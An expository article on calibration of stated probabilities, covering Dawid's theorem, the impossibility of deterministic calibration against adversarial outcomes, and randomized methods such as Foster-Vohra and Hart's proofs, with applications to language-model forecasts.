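# Calibration of language models' stated probabilities when outcomes are adversarial or non-binary

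## What calibration means and what a guarantee has to assume

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. The idea developed in weather forecasting, where a meteorologist gives a probability of rain for each day and learns a day later whether it rained. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave a definition that statisticians and computer scientists still use.

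*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) took 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where traders bet on events, and asked six models for a single probability on each. If a model answers 0.7, it is not obvious what would make that answer right, because the event either happened or it did not. As *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) notes about rain, one outcome cannot refute any forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

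A stated probability of 0.7 can't be checked against the true probability, because we observe only whether the event happened. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) starts with this problem, and Dawid doubted that a true probability has much practical meaning for a single day's rain. Calibration avoids the problem by comparing forecasts only with outcomes, but it doesn't determine a single correct forecast for each day. One calibrated forecaster can say 60% for a given day and another 30%, and neither is wrong, because the two average over different sets of days.

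Calibration is still useful, mainly to people who act on someone else's forecasts. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that probability was at least 0.1. Someone who has only calibrated forecasts should apply the same rule to them, because no other rule based on those forecasts alone does better.

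Everything so far applies to a completed record. It is harder to determine whether a forecaster can guarantee calibration in advance, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise, even if an opponent chooses them to make the forecasts miscalibrated. The answer depends on whether the forecaster randomizes and on when its stated probability becomes known. Below, the Forecaster is whoever or whatever states the probabilities (a person, an algorithm or a language model), and Nature is whoever or whatever determines the outcomes.

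### Measuring the gap

Let there be T rounds. In round t the Forecaster states a probability p_t, and the outcome x_t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For each value p that the Forecaster has used, let n(p) be the number of rounds in which it stated p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event happened. Someone who trusted the forecasts would have expected p·n(p) occurrences. The calibration error, in the form that Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, use, adds up the gaps:

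$$\mathrm{CalErr}(T)=\sum_{p}\bigl|\,m(p)-p\cdot n(p)\,\bigr|$$

If the Forecaster says 0.3 forty times and the event happens 17 times, the gap is 17 − 12 = 5. If it also says 0.8 ten times and the event happens six times, the gap is 8 − 6 = 2. The total is 7 over fifty rounds, or 0.14 per round. The gaps are added as absolute values, so too much confidence at one stated value cannot cancel too little at another. Some papers, including *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), use the per-round figure. A guarantee is interesting when the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the error per round shrinks towards zero.

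The count m(p) is informative only if the Forecaster uses the value p many times. If the forecast is different in every round, each value has only one outcome, and the gap is just the distance from the forecast to 0 or 1. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) gives an example with equally many 0s and 1s. Forecasting 0.5 in every round gives a calibration error of zero. Shifting each forecast by a different tiny amount raises the error to roughly half the number of rounds, although the forecasts are the same for any practical purpose.

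The usual remedy is to group nearby values into bins. Language models do some of this grouping without being asked. *Hearsay or Fact?*, a 2026 paper on how models update probabilities, cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that the confidence models put into words is mostly a multiple of 5. When the values are finer, researchers group them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) sorts a model's stated chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures into bins 0.1 wide and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of problems solved.

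Binning after the fact brings its own arbitrariness. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor that says slightly less than 0.5 for an event that never happens and slightly more than 0.5 for one that always does. With an even number of equal bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the measured error per round is close to one half. With an odd number, both forecasts land in the middle bin and the error is zero. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by making the Forecaster choose from a finite list fixed beforehand, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider this a mild restriction, since many weather forecasters round to one decimal place anyway. The choice of list does involve a trade-off. Few values mean coarse rounding, and many values mean few rounds behind each one, so that chance fluctuations take up more of the measured error.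 (Another way out is to replace the measure with a smooth one, which pools nearby values gradually and so does not jump.)

### What calibration leaves out

Foster and Vohra give a small example of what calibration misses. The outcomes over five rounds are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. One forecaster says 0.5 every time, another says 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and a third says 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1.

The first forecaster is close to calibrated, since its forecasts implied 2.5 occurrences and there were 2, but they don't distinguish the rounds in which the event happened from the rest. The second is perfect. The third clearly distinguishes those rounds but is miscalibrated, because none of the events it called 10% likely happened and all of the events it called 90% likely did.

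After five rounds, the first and third Forecasters have the same calibration error, 0.5. The third's error is the sum of a gap of 0.3 at the value 0.1 and a gap of 0.2 at the value 0.9. If the alternation continues for 1,000 rounds, the first Forecaster's constant forecast of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, while the third's error grows to 100, or 0.1 per round. Judged by calibration alone, the uninformative constant forecast scores much better. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2011) write in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* that a weatherman who forecasts this way "should be fired immediately".

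The Brier score gives the opposite ranking. It is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better:

$$B=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-x_t)^2$$

The constant forecast scores 0.25, because it misses by 0.5 in every round. The third Forecaster misses by 0.1 in every round and scores 0.01.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the disagreement by splitting the score in two. They treat forecasting as two separate jobs. One is sorting the rounds into bins, where all rounds with the same forecast share a bin. The other is putting a label on each bin, namely the probability stated there. Write f(p) = m(p)/n(p) for the frequency with which events in the bin labelled p actually happened. Then

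$$B=\underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,f(p)\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part measures how far the labels are from the frequencies. It is a squared version of the calibration error above, and over a long run its per-round average goes to zero if and only if that of the calibration error does. Refinement measures how mixed the bins are. It is zero if every bin holds only events that happened or only events that did not, and changing the labels doesn't affect it as long as the bins stay separate.

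| Forecasts | Calibration error (total) | Calibration part of Brier | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Nearly all of the constant forecast's score is refinement, because it puts all five rounds in one bin and no relabelling can separate them. The third Forecaster sorted the rounds perfectly, and only its labels are wrong. Anyone looking back at the record could correct them by reading 0.1 as 0 and 0.9 as 1.

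Studies of language models often report a three-part version that goes back to Murphy in 1973, as Li and colleagues do. Its "reliability" term is the calibration part. Refinement is "uncertainty" minus "resolution", where uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall, and resolution is larger the more that frequency differs between bins.

People seek guarantees about calibration, even if the Brier score is the better test of skill, because no Forecaster can guarantee a low Brier score without assuming something about the world. When the outcomes are independent tosses of a fair coin, refinement stays near 0.25 whatever the Forecaster does. The Forecaster can still be calibrated by always forecasting 0.5, which matches the coin's long-run frequency.

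### Where the outcomes come from

The most familiar assumption is that the outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A researcher who measures a model's calibration on a benchmark and expects it to hold for new questions is assuming something like this. Calibration is then easy, because a Forecaster can state the overall frequency every time, or learn it if it is unknown. Dawid gives the example of a rule that, after n rounds with r occurrences, forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), so that seven rainy days out of ten give a forecast of 8/12, or about 0.67. These forecasts settle at the long-run frequency and are therefore calibrated. The same is true for any sequence whose running frequency settles down, whether or not the outcomes are independent, which is one reason Dawid thought simple calibration was a poor test of the independence assumption.

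The weak point is the assumption that questions come from a fixed distribution. Li and colleagues found that Brier scores varied more between question categories than between the Claude models they compared. If a model is tested mainly on weather questions and then used on sports questions, its test record no longer guarantees its calibration, because the new questions come from a different distribution.

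Dawid instead assumed that outcomes come from the forecaster's own prior, a probability distribution over everything that might happen. The forecaster is a Bayesian, so each day's forecast is the prior's probability for tomorrow given all that has happened so far. The prior can be anything, and successive days can depend on each other in any way. Dawid proved that under this assumption the forecaster will be calibrated with probability one. This holds for all the days on which it forecast roughly 30%, and for any infinite selection of days, provided that each day is chosen before its outcome is known.

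The "probability one" in the theorem is the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes what a Bayesian must believe about its own calibration, and its actual record can still be poor. Dawid himself stressed this difficulty. Suppose that, over many days, 80% of temperatures come out above the values that the forecaster had given an even chance of being exceeded. An observer would conclude that the forecasts run low. The forecaster, if consistent, would have to attribute the record to luck, because its prior gave such a record essentially no chance.

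The result also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, a Bayesian who considers the order of the events irrelevant expects to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. The models that Li and colleagues tested received no feedback, as each was given only a question and not the outcomes of earlier ones.

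The remaining option is to assume nothing about the outcomes. They may follow a distribution, drift, or be chosen by somebody who knows the Forecaster's method and wants it to fail. The guarantee has to hold for every sequence of outcomes, so it also covers those that aren't adversarial.

### The forecasting game

Theorists state the assumption-free problem as a game over T rounds. In the version that Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues set out, each round goes as follows:

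1. The Forecaster looks at all past forecasts and outcomes and chooses a lottery over the values it might announce, for example 70% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds.
2. Nature, with the same history in view, picks the outcome.
3. The Forecaster draws its number from the lottery, and both the number and the outcome become public.

After round T one computes the calibration error. The Forecaster wants it small and Nature wants it large.

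This is the simultaneous protocol. Nature may know the Forecaster's method, including the probabilities it uses to randomize, but not which number will be drawn. In the leaked protocol, steps 2 and 3 are swapped, so Nature sees the announced number before it fixes the outcome. The standard example, from Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, is a rainmaker who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* notes that randomizing does not help against such an opponent, because the opponent responds only to the announced number.

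The two protocols are equivalent for a Forecaster that does not randomize, because Nature can compute the next forecast from the history and the method and so learns nothing new from seeing it. This is why no deterministic rule stays calibrated on every sequence, as Oakes (1985) and Dawid showed.

Which protocol applies depends on who sees the forecast and when. Posting a model's estimate of tomorrow's rainfall online does not affect the rain, so the simultaneous protocol is a fair description. If a company publishes a model's estimate that a supplier will miss a deadline, the supplier may read it and work extra hours to finish on time. This is a leak even if the supplier isn't trying to make the forecast wrong.

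Adversaries also differ in whether they react to the past. Ji and Gu define an adaptive adversary as one whose choice in each round may depend on all earlier forecasts and outcomes. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first round. It may know the Forecaster's method and plan against it, but it cannot respond to the numbers the Forecaster's lotteries produce. Every oblivious adversary is a special case of an adaptive one, so a guarantee against adaptive adversaries covers both. Proofs that calibration is hard carry over in the opposite direction, because if oblivious adversaries can defeat every Forecaster, adaptive ones can too.

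The guarantee assumes no probability distribution over outcomes. The only probabilities it needs are those of the Forecaster's own coin flips. Ji and Gu give the Forecaster one random variable, drawn before play and independently of the adversary, and for a fixed sequence of outcomes they average the error over that variable alone. Nature may also randomize, but a bound that holds against every deterministic way of choosing outcomes also holds against any random choice among them. So when Foster and Vohra write that a randomized forecaster is "almost surely" calibrated on every sequence, the probability is over the forecaster's randomization. Dawid's theorem also holds "with probability one", but there the probability is over the weather and is only as good as the prior it came from.

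## Why no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid's theorem shows that a Bayesian forecaster will be calibrated with probability 1, but only under the forecaster's own prior. It left open whether some prior could guarantee calibration on every sequence of outcomes, but no prior can, and neither can any other deterministic method.

### A Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated

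The Bayesian in the theorem is coherent, which means that its probabilities fit together so that no combination of bets at its stated odds is sure to lose. An observer picks a set of days on which to check the forecasts. Among the first k days, let $\nu_k$ be the number of days the observer has picked, $\bar x_k$ the share of them on which the event happened, and $\bar p_k$ the average forecast for them. Dawid proved that, for any admissible selection, the prior gives probability one to the following:

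$$\text{if }\nu_k\to\infty,\ \text{ then }\ \bar x_k-\bar p_k\to 0$$

A selection is admissible if the observer decides whether to include each day using only what the forecaster knew the day before. The observer may pick Mondays, days that follow a rainy day, or days with a forecast between 25% and 35%, since the forecast is known in advance. An observer who saw the outcomes first could pick only dry days and would find no rain on them, however good the forecasts were.

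The proof depends on the misses, where a miss is the outcome minus the forecast. Under the prior, each day's expected miss is zero given everything that came before. An observer who knows only the past therefore cannot pick out days on which the misses tend to be positive or negative, and the average miss over a long selection approaches zero.

Dawid called the implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, as far as anyone can judge from a finite record, and a sensible forecaster knows this. Yet a coherent forecaster must give its own miscalibration a probability of zero. This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nothing possible should get probability zero. Nobody can follow the rule exactly when the possibilities form a continuum, like the points on a dartboard, because there are too many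 for each to have a probability above zero. Dawid therefore exempted events that one can safely ignore, such as an idealized dart hitting one exact point, but he didn't think miscalibration was one of them.

The theorem also rules out adjusting a forecast to match the forecaster's past record. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%, and the forecaster has again arrived at 30%. It already took that record into account, so 30% is its probability given the record. Changing the forecast to 20% would give it two probabilities for the same event on the same information. Dawid advised treating a prior like a computer system for medical diagnosis, which people use while it works and change or discard when it stops working. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will improve the forecasts.

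Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, was less troubled. Coherence requires only internal consistency, so a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane added that a complete prior would have to specify how the forecaster would respond to every future observation and every new meteorological theory, which no one can do. His comment makes the theorem less alarming, but also a weaker reason to trust anyone's forecasts.

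The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated whatever happened. Dawid called such a prior "self-calibrating" and doubted that one existed.

### An opponent who contradicts every forecast

Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. In his proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is a, it rains independently with chance f(a), where f is a function chosen so that f(a) never equals a. The frequency of rain on days with forecast a therefore settles at f(a) instead of a. Such a function must be discontinuous, because a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself always leaves at least one number unchanged.

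Dawid published a proof of his own in the same issue. The usual version of the argument, which V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, sets out, doesn't involve chance at all:

1. The Forecaster doesn't randomize, so each forecast is a function of the past. Earlier forecasts are themselves functions of earlier outcomes, so the outcomes so far fix the next forecast.
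2. Nature knows this function and can compute the next forecast before it chooses the outcome.
3. Nature chooses 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 if it is 0.5 or more.

It follows that the calibration error after T rounds is at least T/2. Take any value p below 0.5 that the Forecaster has stated n(p) times. The event happened in all of those rounds, so m(p) = n(p), and the gap is (1 − p)·n(p), which is more than n(p)/2. For a value p of 0.5 or more, the event never happened, and the gap is p·n(p), which is at least n(p)/2. Every round belongs to exactly one value, so

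$$\mathrm{CalErr}(T)=\sum_{p<0.5}(1-p)\,n(p)+\sum_{p\ge 0.5}p\,n(p)\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2}$$

The error per round therefore never falls below one half, so no deterministic Forecaster can guarantee less. A Forecaster that predicts 0.5 in every round guarantees an error of at most one half per round, because its total calibration error is the distance between the number of 1s and T/2, which can't exceed T/2. In the worst case, a deterministic Forecaster that learns from past outcomes can't do better than this constant forecast.

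Pooling the forecasts into two groups, below 0.5 and 0.5 or above, doesn't help either, because all the misses within a group have the same sign and can't cancel. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Gordon Belot calls a forecaster "high-low calibrated" if the average miss tends to zero in both groups, and he notes that almost any interesting definition of calibration implies high-low calibration.

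The second premise is needed only to produce the bad sequence on purpose. Such a sequence exists for every deterministic method, whether or not anyone computes it, so no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence.

### Laplace's rule against this opponent

Dawid's example of a rule that learns the overall frequency, (ones so far + 1)/(rounds so far + 2), is known as Laplace's rule. It is a good test case because it is coherent. It is what a Bayesian forecasts if they regard the rounds as independent with a common unknown frequency, and consider all frequencies equally likely at the start. Against the opponent just described, it begins as follows:

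| Round | Ones so far | Forecast | Outcome | Gap between forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.57 |

The pattern continues forever. After an even number of rounds, half the outcomes are 1s, so the rule gives exactly 1/2 and Nature plays 0. The rule then gives slightly less than 1/2, and Nature plays 1. The calibration error is about 3.34 after six rounds and about 501.5 after 1,000 rounds, the latter being just over 0.5 per round.

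The overall averages don't reveal a problem. After 1,000 rounds the event has happened exactly half the time, and the average forecast is 0.4985. If an observer pooled all the forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55, the average miss in that band would shrink towards zero. Laplace's rule therefore passes a coarse calibration test on this run, and still has an error of more than one half per round when the test keeps 0.4995 apart from 0.5. (A definition that measures how far the forecasts are from calibrated ones, taken up later, is much kinder to this run.)

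The outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, so an observer who checks only the days after a 0 finds that the event always happens, even though the forecasts stay below one half. Small differences between nearby forecasts therefore do not fully explain the failure. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) uses the alternating sequence to make the same point about a constant forecast of 0.5, which passes a test of the overall average although the outcomes look nothing like coin tosses.

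A rule that forecasts alternating outcomes would predict this sequence perfectly, but Nature would then play a different one. If the Forecaster says 0, 1, 0, 1, Nature plays 1, 0, 1, 0. Every deterministic method is miscalibrated on some sequences, though another method may forecast those same sequences well.

Laplace's rule is coherent, so Dawid's theorem applies to it, and the Bayesian who uses it is certain that this run won't happen. The opponent always picks an outcome that the Forecaster gave a probability of at most one half, so the Forecaster's probability for the run so far at least halves every round. It is 1/140 for the six outcomes in the table and below one in a million after 20 rounds. The run counts against the forecasts because it fails a check that the observer could have specified in advance. Its small probability alone wouldn't count against them, since every particular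 run of 20 fair coin tosses is about as improbable.

### How common the bad sequences are

A single sequence on which a forecaster is miscalibrated rules out a guarantee of calibration, but such sequences might be rare. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since 1985 about how common they are, and disagree mainly about what "common" should mean when there are infinitely many sequences.

Belot reports that Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that, for every forecasting system, there are uncountably many sequences on which it is not high-low calibrated. The system fails on any sequence that contradicts its forecast in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the outcomes can be anything. These exceptions soon become too rare to affect the averages, and there are uncountably many ways to fill them in. Schervish also proved the stronger result that there are uncountably many sequences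 on which every computable forecasting system fails. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

This mattered to Dawid because he wanted to build a theory of objective probability on calibration. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he proved that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a demanding calibration test on the same outcomes must eventually agree. He proposed treating the agreed values as the correct probabilities for those outcomes, relative to the information used. No computable system passes the test on Schervish's sequences, so there are no agreed values to treat as correct. Dawid replied that these sequences are still sparse in one sense, because every computable Bayesian system assigns probability zero to the whole set of them.

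In 2013, Belot used topology instead of probability to prove that failure of high-low calibration is typical for any forecasting system. "Typical" here means that the sequences on which the system is high-low calibrated form a meagre set, which is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite beginning can be extended to a longer finite beginning that no sequence in the set shares.

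His proof uses the Banach–Mazur game, in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding any finite string of 0s and 1s. Player 1 wins if the forecaster is calibrated on the finished sequence, and Player 2 wins otherwise. Oxtoby proved in 1957 that the calibrated sequences form a meagre set if and only if Player 2 has a winning strategy.

Player 2 wins by contradicting every forecast for long enough. On each turn she continues until the average miss is at least 0.25 on days with forecasts below 0.5, or below −0.25 on the other days. She can always reach one of these thresholds because Player 1 has added only finitely many rounds. Suppose Player 1 leaves 1,000 low-forecast days with an average miss of zero. If Player 2 adds another 1,000 low-forecast days, each with a miss above 0.5, the average rises above 0.25. If the forecaster switches to high forecasts, the misses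 accumulate on those days instead. At least one of the two averages reaches its threshold infinitely often, so it can't converge to zero.

Each computable forecasting system is calibrated only on a meagre set of sequences. There are only countably many such systems, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so no computable system is calibrated on a typical sequence. The set that Dawid called sparse therefore contains almost every sequence in the topological sense.

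It doesn't follow that anyone should expect such a sequence. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues show in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that, in a sequence typical by this standard, the running frequency of 1s never settles but comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 again and again. The sequences in which it settles at one half form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces one of them with probability one. Player 2 could also bring about these swings by adding ever longer blocks of 0s and then of 1s. A forecaster who gave probability one to whatever is typical would be certain of the swings before seeing any data, and would stay certain whatever the data were.

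Schervish's count is the least informative of these results. It shows that the failures are uncountable, but so are the sequences on which a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated. An uncountable set can also be small both in probability and topologically, as Belot explains in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), using the Cantor set as an example.

Dawid's reply is stronger but limited. All computable priors assign probability zero to the set of sequences that defeat every computable system, but they don't agree about the set that defeats one particular system. A forecaster who always says 30% assigns probability zero to its own failure, yet it fails with probability one if the outcomes are fair coin tosses. The opponent's sequence against a computable forecaster is also computable, so some other computable system predicts it perfectly, as with the alternating run above. Dawid's reply therefore doesn't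 show that the sequence is improbable under both systems.

Anyone who expects ordinary, non-adversarial outcomes is making an assumption about the world, because judging which sequences are likely requires a probability distribution. An opponent needs only one sequence on which the forecaster is miscalibrated, so it doesn't matter how common such sequences are.

### Whether the certainty is rational

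Belot's stronger claim is that Bayesians who identify rationality with coherence are in an awkward position, because they have to be certain of success at a task while knowing that, by the topological standard, they fail at it on typical sequences. He grants that this needn't trouble a practical statistician. Cisewski and colleagues fault the standard and propose judging a forecaster's modesty by whether people with different opinions come to agree as they share evidence. In *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Gong, Kadane and colleagues argue that some priors that other philosophers had offered as modest can lead to growing certainty in a false hypothesis.

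The Bayesian's certainty can be challenged without topology. A forecaster who suspects that Nature is contradicting its forecasts should be able to allow for this, but sometimes no coherent forecast does. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that Nature is playing the strategy above, and that otherwise the event has a 50% chance. If it plans to say less than 0.5, its probability for the event should be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it plans to say 0.5 or more, its probability should be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Either way, the probability is inconsistent with the plan. A less confident prior therefore wouldn't fix the Bayesian's certainty, because a prior can't include this kind of opponent.

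Dawid's later view is probably the most defensible. In his 2004 paper he regards a statement with probability one as a way to test the model that implies it. If a model gives probability one to calibration on some selection of days, and the forecasts are miscalibrated there, the model has failed and its user should replace it. The user can therefore doubt the model even when it implies that calibration is certain. Dawid acknowledges that a conclusive test usually needs infinitely many observations. In practice the user has to settle for an event that depends on finitely many observations and has a very small probability under the model. The user must choose this event in advance and decide how small its probability needs to be.

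### A language model with fixed answers

A language model that always picks its most probable next token gives the same answer to the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences between runs. If the prompt contains only the question and the record so far, the model is a deterministic Forecaster. The argument above then applies to it, regardless of its size, its training, or how long it reasons before answering.

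Correcting the stated probabilities afterwards doesn't help if the correction follows a fixed formula. A developer who finds that the model's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time might replace every 90% with 80%. This may work well on ordinary questions, but the corrected forecast is still a fixed function of the prompt. The same is true if the developer puts the model's past errors into the prompt and asks it to adjust.

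To exploit a deterministic forecaster, an opponent has to predict its forecast and control the outcome. Anyone who can run the same model on the same prompt can easily predict the forecast. A supplier who knows that a customer asks a particular model about late deliveries could ask the same question first, and deliver on time only if the model gives a delay a high probability. If the prompt contains information that the supplier doesn't have, the supplier may be unable to work out the forecast. A sequence of outcomes on which the model is miscalibrated would still exist, but the supplier could then produce it only by luck or by seeing the forecast.

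Most deployed models sample their answers, so the same prompt can give 0.4 one time and 0.6 another. This randomness doesn't protect the Forecaster under the leaked protocol. The error is still at least T/2, because that calculation depends only on the announced numbers and the outcomes that followed.

Randomizing can help only if the opponent can't see the number drawn before choosing the outcome. Foster and Vohra introduced the randomized solution in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), which describes a game that the opponent, Nature, wins if the forecaster may not randomize. The ordinary variation in a model's answers isn't enough. If the samples for a question range from 0.62 to 0.68, an opponent who knows this chooses 0 whichever number will be drawn. The forecaster has to randomize between values on both sides of the point at which the opponent would change its choice, and those values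 have to be close together. V'yugin proved that if the possible forecasts are at least Δ apart, an opponent who knows the probability of each forecast but not which one will be drawn can keep the error from vanishing. The total error for forecasts on one side of 0.5, divided by the number of all rounds, keeps returning to about Δ/4 or more, which is 0.025 for forecasts in steps of 0.1.

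## How randomized forecasts stay calibrated against any opponent

The opponent in the previous section wins because it can work out the next forecast before it chooses the outcome. A forecaster can prevent this by drawing each forecast at random, provided that the opponent must fix the outcome before the draw. This works even if the opponent knows the probabilities used in the draw. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that such a forecaster can keep its calibration error per round below any level it chooses, whatever the opponent does. Hart recalls that journals repeatedly rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

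### What the theorem guarantees

In the form that Foster and Hart use, the theorem says that for every ε > 0 there is a randomized forecasting method with

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \sup_{\text{Nature}}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CalErr}(T)]}{T}\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The supremum runs over every way of choosing outcomes, including adaptive ones. Because it is inside the limit, the same number of rounds is enough to get close to ε against any opponent.

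The theorem holds only under the simultaneous protocol, because under the leaked protocol Nature can still contradict every number. The expectation is over the Forecaster's draws, and also over Nature's if Nature randomizes.

An unlucky series of draws can still give a larger error than the expected one. Foster and colleagues bound this risk: with probability at least 1 − η, the error per round is at most a constant times $T^{-1/3}\sqrt{\log(8/\eta)}$. (With more than two possible outcomes, their rate is slower.)

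A fixed ε leaves a small error per round that never goes away. To make this error shrink toward zero, the Forecaster can restart the method on longer and longer blocks of rounds, with a smaller ε each time.

### Hart's proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995. It starts with a much easier problem, in which the Forecaster knows Nature's strategy. Because Nature may randomize too, the Forecaster knows the probability q_t of the event in the coming round, given the history, but not the outcome.

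1. Fix the number of rounds T and a grid of N values at the midpoints of N equal intervals. For N = 10 these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Every probability is within 1/(2N) of a grid value.
2. In each round the Forecaster computes q_t and announces the nearest grid value, p_t.
3. Each miss splits into two parts, x_t − p_t = (x_t − q_t) + (q_t − p_t). The second part is rounding, which is at most 1/(2N) per round and so at most T/(2N) in total.
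4. The first part is noise. Given the past, x_t − q_t has mean zero and a variance of at most 1/4, so over n rounds with the same forecast the noise adds up to about ½√n at most. The total is largest when the N values share the rounds equally, which gives N · ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT).

Against a known strategy, the Forecaster therefore achieves

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CalErr}(T)]\ \le\ \frac{T}{2N}+\frac{\sqrt{NT}}{2}$$

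So far, the Forecaster is a Bayesian with a correct prior, as in Dawid's theorem, and the noise averages out for the same reason. The final step removes the need for a correct prior.

5. Treat forecasting as a game between two players, with the calibration error as the payoff. Both the grid and the number of rounds are finite, so each player has finitely many deterministic plans. Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) then applies. If the Forecaster has a good reply to every mixed strategy of Nature, it also has a single mixed strategy that does equally well against all of them.

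This step is valid because there are finitely many plans and the players may randomize over them. In general, having a good reply to each of the opponent's plans doesn't imply having a single reply that is good against all of them. In matching pennies, a player who knows the odds with which the opponent shows heads can win at least half the time, and a player who doesn't know them can still secure half by tossing a coin. Without randomizing, the second player has no such guarantee, just as a deterministic Forecaster cannot guarantee calibration.

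With T rounds and N forecast values, Hart's bound is the sum of a rounding term, T/(2N), and a noise term, √(NT)/2, so adding forecast values reduces the first term and increases the second. The terms are equal when N is T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3)/2. For a million rounds, this means 100 values and 5,000 for each term, which gives a total of 10,000, or 0.01 per round. With only 10 values, the rounding term is 50,000 and the noise term is about 1,600. With 1,000 values, they are 500 and about 15,800.

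The proof shows that a good lottery exists but doesn't give a way to find it. A computer could in principle solve the game, but a plan has to specify a forecast for every possible history. With 10 grid values and 1,000 rounds, the last round alone has 20^999 possible histories.

### An algorithm that hedges between two neighbours

Foster and Hart give a method for yes-or-no events that is simple enough to run by hand. For each value p on the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, the Forecaster keeps a running sum of outcome minus forecast over the rounds in which it announced p. In the notation used so far, this sum is

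$$G(p)=m(p)-p\cdot n(p)$$

A positive G(p) is a surplus, meaning that the event happened more often than the forecasts implied, and a negative one is a shortfall. The calibration error is the sum of all the G(p), each made positive. In every round the Forecaster does the following:

1. If some grid value has G(p) = 0, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values a < b with a surplus at a and a shortfall at b.
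3. Announce a with probability |G(b)| / (|G(a)| + |G(b)|), and otherwise announce b.

Such neighbours always exist in step 2. A forecast of 0 can never build up a shortfall, since the event can't happen less than 0% of the time, and a forecast of 1 can never build up a surplus, so the sign has to change from plus to minus somewhere between them.

The probabilities in step 3 make the weighted sums cancel, so P(a)G(a) + P(b)G(b) = 0, where P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of announcing a and b.

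To see why neither outcome does much harm, let S be the sum of the squares of all the G(p). When the Forecaster announces p and the outcome is x, G(p) changes by x − p, and S changes by

$$2\,G(p)\,(x-p)+(x-p)^2$$

The second term is never more than 1. The expected value of the first term is

$$2w(x-a)-2w(x-b)=2w(b-a)=\frac{2w}{N}$$

This term no longer contains the outcome x, so Nature can't influence it. If the event happens, a surplus at a grows and a shortfall at b shrinks, and if it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. The Forecaster sets the probabilities of forecasting a and b so that these effects cancel, except for a small error due to the distance between a and b.

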